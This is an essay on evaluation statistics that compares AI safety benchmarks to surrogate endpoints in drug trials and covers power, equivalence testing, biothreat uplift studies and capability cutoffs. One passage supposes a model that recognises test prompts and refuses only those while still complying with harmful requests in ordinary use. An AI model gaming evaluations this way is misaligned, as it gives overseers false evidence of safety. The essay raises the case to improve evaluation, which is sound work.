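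Because the new trial only estimates the drug's effect on blood pressure, the cautious rule is to compare the lower bound of the estimate's confidence interval with the threshold. A measured reduction of 6 mmHg would pass if the interval ran from 4.5 to 7.5, but not if it ran from 3 to 9.

The threshold rises when the validation is weaker. The table shows the threshold when the points are twice as scattered around the line, and when there are only six past trials instead of a great many. The treatments in those six trials lowered blood pressure by 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 mmHg.

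| Past trials | Threshold when s = 4 | Threshold when s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A great many | 3.9 mmHg | 7.8 mmHg |
| Six | 6.1 mmHg | 16.2 mmHg |

In the worst case, a new drug would have to lower blood pressure by more than any of the six earlier drugs did before we could confidently predict that it prevents strokes. Blood pressure is then useless in practice as a surrogate, even though the best guess from the fitted line is still that lowering it prevents strokes.

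With a great many trials and s = 4, the threshold is 3.9 mmHg. If these drugs also cause 4 strokes per 1,000 through some other route, the intercept is −4 and the threshold rises to 5.9 mmHg. A minimal important difference in the outcome also raises the surrogate's threshold. If the drugs cause no such extra strokes, but patients would accept the side effects only in return for at least 6 fewer strokes per 1,000, the lower limit has to reach 6 rather than zero, and the threshold is 6.9 mmHg.

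These figures look more exact than they are. According to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025), when there are few trials, the prediction interval depends on strong assumptions that the data can hardly test, so a nominal 95% interval may contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. Researchers also borrow thresholds from other diseases. In one heart failure trial, researchers aimed for a 40-metre gain in the distance patients could walk in six minutes, a threshold they took partly from trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension because nobody had the data for their own patients.

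### Surrogates in drug approval

The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate if it has enough evidence that the surrogate predicts how patients feel, function or survive. For serious diseases, it can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer fails to do so.

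*Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises how this works in practice. Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates it has accepted or would accept, which now lists more than 200. The table does not include the evidence for any of them, and companies use it as a guide to what the agency will accept.

For cancer drugs, the evidence that a surrogate predicts survival is often poor. In a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. A wider review, which Manyara and colleagues cite, found that 52% of the surrogates in cancer trials had a low correlation with survival (0.7 or less) and 23% had a high one (0.85 or more). When the correlation is low, a good result on the surrogate does little to predict how long patients will live. The drug may still extend life, since later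 treatments can hide a real benefit.

The confirmatory trial should show whether the drug helps patients, but it can take many years. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff had advised against approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, and when the memo appeared no completed study had confirmed a benefit for patients. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced a protein in the brain, although the agency's statisticians had found no association between that reduction and how patients fared in the main trials.

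A manufacturer whose drug is already on sale has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit the surrogate. The memo therefore proposes that public agencies fund such studies, and that the FDA review its table every year and drop surrogates that fail.

Researchers who use a surrogate can at least be open about what they are assuming, and two checklists from 2024 set out what to report. The CONSORT extension covers reports of finished trials, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) covers trial protocols. Under SPIRIT-Surrogate, researchers should state in the protocol that the primary outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They should explain why they need a surrogate, which others they considered, and what evidence supports their choice for the specific treatment,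 disease and population, or say that there is none. They should also state whether they chose the sample size to detect an effect large enough to predict a real benefit, whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms, and how they plan to check the result against the real outcome.

The CONSORT extension repeats most of this and adds that researchers should interpret their findings in light of how well the surrogate predicts the outcome. Neither checklist sets a minimum standard of validation, so a trial with a poor surrogate can comply fully by reporting that the surrogate is poor. Even that would be an improvement, since of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as their primary outcome, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. Under both checklists, researchers should also tell participants that the trial uses a surrogate, but Manyara and colleagues could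 not find a protocol that did this well enough to serve as an example.

The extensions also encourage researchers to record the real outcome even when a trial is too small to support firm conclusions about it. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but more patients died on it. The investigators were also counting deaths, so they discovered this and ended the trial early.

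### Benchmarks as surrogates for harm

In an AI evaluation, the new model or safeguard corresponds to the drug, the benchmark score to the surrogate, and the harm done by the model or by people using it to the outcome. To validate a benchmark at the level of trials, researchers would need the change in score and the change in harm for many pairs of models. A developer could plausibly collect this data from ordinary use for common harms, such as bad medical advice. For an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, there are few or no outcomes to plot.

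*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is a plausible mechanism, the next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome, and the highest is trial-level evidence. Benchmarks for catastrophic harm mostly remain at the lowest level. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about viruses could plausibly help someone make one. But a plausible mechanism can mislead, as it did when doctors expected that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths.

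Researchers can learn more from an intermediate outcome, one that is closer to the harm than a written test but safe to observe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a pre-registered randomised trial that measured such an outcome in 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use leading AI models of the time, while the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

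Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 7 in favour of AI. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

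OpenAI's o3, a model of that generation, scored 43.8% on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Anyone who used o3's score to predict how much the model would help novices would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found. Novices may not know what to ask or may misread a correct answer, and they still need the manual skill to do the laboratory work.

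The written test may still be a useful proxy. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* describes simulated cancer-screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths, so many would find an effect on the surrogate alone. The laboratory trial also had a limited chance of detecting an effect, because so few people in either group finished. Its results are compatible with AI doubling the completion rate and also with AI making no difference.

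The trial supplies only one data point for validation, and it takes at least three to fit a line and see how far the points lie from it. The models also date from mid-2025, so newer ones could give a different result. Completing the tasks is itself a surrogate for an attack, which would also need materials, secrecy and a motive.

More trials like this one would still be valuable because they would let a developer set a limit on the change in a score. As in a non-inferiority trial, the upper bound of the predicted rise in the outcome has to stay within what the developer can tolerate.

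Suppose that many trials had shown the completion rate rising by half a percentage point for each extra point on a written test, with a prediction margin of 6 points either way. A developer that could tolerate a rise of 10 points in the completion rate could then accept a new model that scored up to 8 points higher on the test, because

0.5 × 8 + 6 = 10

If the margin were 12 points, the developer could not accept even a model with an unchanged score, because the upper limit would already be 12. Weak validation therefore reduces the increase in a dangerous capability that a developer can accept, just as it raises the improvement a drug has to show. Developers with no validation cannot calculate such a limit, and should say that their cutoff is based on judgement.

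The FDA's accelerated approval suggests a reasonable compromise. A regulator could let a developer rely on an unvalidated benchmark for a fixed period if the developer pays for a laboratory trial or something comparable. The history of eteplirsen is a good argument for making the permission expire automatically.

A model's answers may well depend on whether it recognises a test. This problem has no real counterpart in medicine, because a patient's blood pressure depends little, if at all, on whether the patient has worked out what the trial is for. Suppose a model complies with 6% of harmful requests, both in tests and in ordinary use. Its developer retrains it, and it learns to recognise 90% of the test prompts and refuse all of those, while behaving as before everywhere else. Its test score falls from 6% to 0.6%, but it still complies with 6% of harmful requests in ordinary use.

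Validation on earlier models does not show that a score will track conduct in a model that can tell a test from ordinary use. If the score tracked conduct closely in ten earlier models that lacked this ability, a line fitted to those ten would predict a large improvement in an eleventh that scored much better only because it recognised the test. A developer would have to check each new model for this ability, for example by comparing its behaviour on test prompts with its behaviour on requests taken from real use.

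## Calculating whether an evaluation can detect the chosen change

Even a proxy that predicts harm well is of little use if the test is too small to detect the change that matters. The developer with 500 requests has this problem. Its current model complied with 20 of them and the successor with 30, a rise from 4% to 6%. If each version answered its own independent set of 500 requests, the standard error of the difference is

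√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = 0.0138

or about 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. The rise is therefore 2 points, give or take about 2.7, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.7. The successor might be slightly safer than the old model, or it might comply more than twice as often.

The developer could have worked this out before running the test. To detect a true rise from p₁ to p₂, each version has to answer about

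n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test misses one real rise of this size in five. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 1,860. For a rise from 4% to 5%, it is about 6,700.

With only 500 requests per version, the developer would have 31% power to detect a rise from 4% to 6%. The smallest rise it could detect with 80% power is from 4% to about 8%.

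Public test sets have the same weakness. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test, which looks for change in only one direction. The largest of the eight sets she examined has 2,100 prompts and 59% power. AdvBench, a widely cited list of 520 harmful instructions, has 23% power.

### Paired items, related items and repeated runs

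In practice, a developer would probably give both versions the same 500 requests. Only the requests on which the two versions differ then count towards the change. If b is the number that only the successor complies with, and c the number that only the old model complies with, then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that both versions comply with the same 15 requests, the successor with 15 others and the old model with 5 others. The totals are still 30 and 20, but the margin of error falls from 2.7 points to 1.7. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.7, so the rise is statistically significant. If 4% of requests change in this way, a test with 80% power needs only

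n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 780

requests instead of 1,860. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot do this calculation, so developers should also publish how many answers changed in each direction. That number can be surprisingly high. On a control set of factual questions, Gringras found that the scaffold that splits questions into sub-tasks changed 30.9% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although the overall score moved by only 0.8 points.

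Related items have the opposite effect, because they make a test less precise than its size suggests. Many test sets consist of a few templates with small variations, and a model that falls for one variation will often fall for the others. The usual correction divides the number of items by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. If the 500 requests come from 50 templates with ten variations each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 500 requests are then worth about 263 independent ones. The margin of error in the unpaired comparison grows from 2.7 points to 3.7, and the developer needs about 3,500 requests rather than 1,860.

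Repeated runs of the same request are also related items. Suppose the developer runs all 500 requests five times and the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 2,500 answers carry about as much information as 833 independent ones, and the margin of error falls only from 2.7 points to 2.1. Even unlimited runs would leave the margin at 1.9 points, because the developer would still have only a sample of 500 of the requests it might have written. With 2,500 different requests, the margin would be 1.2 points. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, because both versions answer the same easy and hard requests and much of the remaining noise comes from the randomness of single answers.

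The developer also has to be clear about what it is counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which answered each of 328 prompts five times. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the number of harmful answers is closer to what they would experience.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show sameness

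In the unpaired comparison, the interval from −0.7 to 4.7 includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant. The data are also compatible with a doubling of the rate of harmful answers, so they do not show that the successor is as safe as the old model. Many readers would nevertheless conclude that it is if the developer reported "no significant increase in harmful answers", which would be true.

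A smaller test makes it easier to report no significant increase, so a developer who wanted to avoid bad news could test less. With 100 requests per version and counts of 4 and 6, the margin of error on the difference is 6 percentage points, and only a large rise would be significant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The developer first chooses a margin, Δ, and then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a rise of Δ or more, and the other whether they rule out a fall of Δ or more. The two versions count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which means that

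difference + 1.645 × standard error < Δ

difference − 1.645 × standard error > −Δ

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and Δ. (It is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

With a margin of 2 points, the equivalence test would fail even if the successor had complied with exactly 20 requests, just like the old model. The 90% interval for the difference would run from −2.04 to 2.04 points, which extends past the margin, because 500 independent requests per version are too few. For an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no difference, the developer needs about 1,640 requests per version.

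A safety team mostly cares about rises, so it could run only the first test, as in a non-inferiority trial. That takes about 1,190 requests, or about 5,300 if the successor is truly 1 point worse, which is still within the margin. It seems fair that a developer that expects its successor to be slightly worse has to run a much larger test.

An interval can include "no effect" and still be too wide to show equivalence. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated faults in an automated system and checked whether two ways of planting them were equally easy to detect. They had set an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 as practically equivalent. Their interval, 0.42 to 1.04, included 1, meaning no difference, but extended below 0.5, so they did not claim equivalence on this measure.

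### An equivalence test on six models

In the scaffolding study, Gringras ran both kinds of test on the same data. The six models, listed in the table below, were the February 2026 versions. The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the results. Across all four setups, the models gave 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, most of them because a provider had supplied the wrong version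 of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to or took from the share of safe answers.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
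| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

For all models together, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both show a statistically significant drop that is still within the margin. The 90% interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Map-reduce clearly fails, with a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4.

Gringras had built much of the testing software with help from Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and therefore repeated the analysis without that model. The two small drops, for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, were no longer significant. The drop for map-reduce shrank to 5.6 points but remained significant.

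Pre-registration shows that Gringras chose the 2-point margin before seeing the results, but not that 2 points is the right size. Any margin from 1.4 to 6 points would have given the same pooled verdicts. With a 1-point margin, however, neither ReAct nor the multi-agent scaffold would have passed.

The same margin also represents a different relative increase on different benchmarks. When the models answered directly, the rate of unsafe answers was 9.2% on the bias questions and 66.2% on the sycophancy questions. A 2-point rise would therefore increase unsafe answers by more than a fifth on the bias questions but by only 3% on the sycophancy questions. To justify a margin by its consequences, a developer would also have to know how much harm a 2-point change would cause, and Gringras measured only proxies for harm.

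Pooling the models is the bigger problem. The multi-agent scaffold passed as equivalent for all models together, but it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 points and raised Llama's by 3.8. These changes are nearly twice the margin, and they partly cancel out in the average. GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on the bias questions alone, so a company that used it with this scaffold because of the pooled result would have made a bad mistake.

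Pooling across benchmarks hides differences too. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only four of the twelve combinations were equivalent. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy score by just 0.4 points, which was not significant, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8.

A developer should apply the margin to the model and scaffold that it plans to release, rather than to pooled results, because people use one model at a time. This takes more questions per model than pooling does. By Gringras's calculation, 500 questions give 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points for one model on one benchmark, so testing a 2-point margin there would take far more.

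Even a large and statistically significant change may not be a change in safety. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and in map-reduce the calls that answer the separate parts rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama recovered nothing.

The swings of 5 to 20 points between question formats come from a separate experiment, which compared multiple-choice and open versions of 220 items. The open format raised measured safety by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2. The ranking of models also changed, and the least sycophantic was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice but Opus in the open format. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect both format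 and scoring.

When effects vary this much, a single overall safety score is hard to trust. Gringras estimated its reliability with a generalizability coefficient, which is close to 1 if differences in the overall score reflect lasting differences between models, and close to 0 if they mostly reflect which tests were run. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to show whether the overall score is nearly useless or quite good, so the result is a poor basis for grades built from composite scores.

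### What a result with no harmful answers can prove

For the most serious harms, a developer hopes to see no harmful answers from either version, which leaves no difference to analyse. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each of n independent prompts, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

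p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an evaluation finds no failures in 500 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.6%. The bound is much looser for small samples. Zhu and Chang saw no false detections among 20 components in their simulation, so the true rate could be as high as 13.9%. This was acceptable only because they had set a tolerance of 20% in advance.

Kaur's paper of July 2026, a preprint, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares a dangerous model, with harm rate p, to an acceptable one, with a lower rate rp. In her main examples r is 0.5, so the acceptable model does harm half as often. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ for the first and (1 − rp)ⁿ for the second, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

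Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by Λ. To bring Λ down to a target τ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. It takes 299 to ensure that a model with this harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through without a single harmful answer. AdvBench, with its 520 prompts, is large enough for all of these.

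At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same 520 prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should still think there is a 44% chance after a perfect result.

The formula also gives the lowest harm rate that a test of a given size can deal with. If a developer can afford at most 100,000 prompts and wants to halve the odds,

p = −ln 0.5 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

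Below that rate, 100,000 clean answers are not enough. The limit for cutting the odds to a tenth is about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates. But she thinks that where a harm might be this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other evidence.

By the same method, a single harmful answer can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If a dangerous model's rate is 1%, it should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and an acceptable model should produce between two and three, so the acceptable model is more likely to produce exactly one. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is dangerous, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be that the model is acceptable. Stopping a release after any failure therefore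 makes sense for very rare harms but can be a mistake for common ones.

These calculations assume that the prompts are approximately independent, the scoring rule stays fixed, and the harm rate is the same throughout. If the prompts come in families, a clean result is weaker evidence. The results also depend on r. If "acceptable" meant a model that never does harm, r would be 0 and the required numbers would fall by about half. If it meant a rate only 10% lower, they would rise fivefold. Kaur took her harm rates from published estimates, which she admits are sparse, and the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. Her application of it is still valuable because it lets a developer calculate before a test whether a clean result could prove anything.

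Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In an example with invented success rates, Kaur describes a team of testers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. To measure the team's success rate against dangerous models, a developer would have to test the team on a model already known to be dangerous, and Kaur says that almost no developer reports such a figure. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

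### OpenAI's biological-threat study and multiple comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes what the company believed was then the largest human study of how AI affects access to information about biological threats. OpenAI could not settle how large an effect would matter, and critics disputed whether the study had found one.

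The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks covering the stages from planning a biological attack to releasing the agent. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

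GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true averages differ by at least about 0.7 standard deviations. OpenAI kept the study small partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns more about biological weapons.

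OpenAI then made the test stricter with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, someone who runs 50 tests at the 5% level can expect two or three significant results by chance, even if nothing has changed. OpenAI had 50 comparisons, from five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. If it corrected for all of them, each one had to be significant at the 0.1% level, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect rose from 0.7 to about 1.1 standard deviations.

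Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the core objection to the study was its use of this correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for people who search through many results without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

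Marcus is right that the correction was a poor choice for a study meant to give early warning. It reduces false alarms by making missed dangers more likely, and OpenAI wrote that missed dangers could be much worse. But his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. However, the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the better ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group could easily have done better on every task. He also notes that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

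It would also be wrong to pick total accuracy as the main result after seeing that it was significant. The remedy is a larger group of experts and a single pre-registered test, which Marcus proposes for a follow-up study.

An evaluation that covers many kinds of harm may need several tests. If a developer stops a model whenever any of ten tests shows a significant rise, false alarms will accumulate, and correcting for them makes the tests more likely to miss real dangers. The developer could instead require evidence from every test, at the 5% significance level, that any rise is below the margin. A model with too large a rise on even one test then has at most a 5% chance of passing, so no correction is necessary. However, safe models fail more often under this rule. If the tests are independent, a safe model with an 80% chance of passing each one has only an 11% chance of passing all ten,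 so each test needs much higher power.

OpenAI could not have learned from any of this whether a gain of 0.88 points was dangerous. It counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10, and also tried other cutoffs. With the cutoff of 8, GPT-4 increased the count on almost every task, but the increases were not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. Without that number, it could not calculate how many participants it needed, and it had no margin for showing that the uplift was too small to matter.

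## How developers derive and justify capability cutoffs

To find the number that OpenAI lacked in 2024, a developer has to work backwards from the harm it fears. Suppose it fears that a small group with basic scientific training will release a dangerous virus, but believes that most such groups would fail because they cannot plan the work or recover from failed experiments. A model could coach them to do both. To test for that ability, the developer asks volunteers to draft a plan, some with the model and some with only the internet, and experts score the plans. The developer then picks the score at which it will add safeguards.

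The test produces data, but the other steps rest mostly on judgement. Past epidemics give some idea of how many people a virus could kill, but judgements about what holds attackers back depend largely on expert opinion, and the experts disagree. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge (practical know-how picked up in a laboratory) important, but that some think it is less of a barrier than others assume. A written plan tests most of what matters if the doubters are right, but if they are wrong, the developer has tested for the wrong obstacle, and choosing the cutoff carefully won't fix that.

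Cutoffs often come from human scores. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic used the expert virologists' average of 22.1%. That average was measured, but the claim that a model which matches experts on the test would make a novice dangerous is a judgement. For a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's cutoff was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them. It gave no reason for choosing 80%, and 70% would have been just as easy to defend.

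### How far the cutoff moves with its inputs

A developer can make some of this judgement explicit by estimating the expected harm. In an invented example, two groups a year try to release a virus, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Then

expected deaths per year = 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20

If a model multiplies each group's chance of success by an uplift u, it adds 20 × (u − 1) expected deaths a year. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most 30 more. The largest acceptable uplift is

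u = 1 + tolerance / (attempts × chance of success × deaths per success)

which is 1 + 30/20 = 2.5. The developer would require stronger safeguards for any model that makes attackers more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

The table shows what happens to this limit when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 |
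| Ten attempts a year | 1.3 |
| One attempt every two years | 7 |
| 1 in 100 chance of success | 1.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of success | 16 |
| 100,000 deaths per success | 1.15 |
| 1,000 deaths per success | 16 |
| Tolerance of 3 deaths a year | 1.15 |
| Tolerance of 300 deaths a year | 16 |

Probably no one knows the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths to within a factor of three. If the true values are all three times higher than the developer assumed, the limit falls to 1.06, and almost any help would exceed it. If they are all a third of the assumed values, the limit rises to about 40.

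The example also leaves out that a capable model might lead more people to try. If attempts rise from two a year to three, the acceptable uplift falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. It leaves out safeguards too. If they keep nine out of ten attackers from getting any help, the acceptable uplift rises from 2.5 to 16.

The developer still has to turn the uplift into a test score. Suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed. A model that makes each stage 1.2 times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). So if a test covers just one stage, and people without the model succeed at it 25% of the time, the cutoff should be 30%. Applying the overall uplift of 2.5 to this test would put the cutoff at 62.5%, which is far too lax. But if attackers mostly fail in the laboratory, even a large gain on a planning test may not help them, which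 would fit the small effect Hong and colleagues found among novices.

### Should the tolerance come first?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they will tolerate. The developer then builds a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide which safety measures to require.

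The main argument for this approach is that the public cares about harm, and capabilities are only a proxy for it. Koessler and colleagues add that a developer which sets each capability threshold separately may unknowingly accept far more risk from one area, such as cyberattacks, than from another, such as biology. They also observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and rarely how likely it was to do so. A written risk tolerance, like any limit set in advance, is also harder to loosen afterwards.

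Developers have done little to derive or justify their capability cutoffs. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers assessed scored below 25% for defining the risk they will tolerate. A developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders find that level hard to dispute because it is implicit.

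Copying a tolerance from another industry doesn't work well either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. In the invented example, attackers already succeed about once every 500 years. If a model could add at most 1 in a million per year to that risk, the most generous of these limits, the largest acceptable uplift would be a factor of 1.0005, which no useful model could meet. The limits come from activities such as transporting dangerous goods, and AI may have much larger benefits that justify more risk. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, something very few regulators in any industry have attempted.

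But the most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the inputs reliably. There have been few incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion. No single organisation has all the information, because developers know what their AI models can do while governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers and their abilities. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty. If it puts the chance of success at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the acceptable uplift rises from 2.5 to 16, and it would be very hard to prove the company wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, which makes it harder to bias the overall estimate.

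They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that for now developers should base decisions mainly on capabilities, which they can measure more reliably than risk. That seems right, because the inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to justify a precise cutoff. Publishing the calculation still lets outsiders challenge each input, as they can with the margin in a clinical trial.

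### Anthropic's uplift multiples

Anthropic came close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and had to decide whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of stronger measures against misuse and theft. The capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

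In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, which Anthropic chose because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic set its cutoffs as multiples of the control group's score. An uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. The control group averaged 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

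Opus 4 passed under the lower cutoff of 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the cutoff to rule out the capability and released the model with ASL-3 protections. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this step "precautionary and provisional." Sonnet 4 did not get the same protections.

This was a sensible decision, because the trial was too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.5 times from one of 2.8 times. Anthropic reports both the 25% and the 63% as plus or minus 13. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine members, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. The uplift also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15 times, above the cutoff.

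A bigger problem is that no model could have reached the upper cutoff in this trial by either measure. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, its maximum was 0.75.

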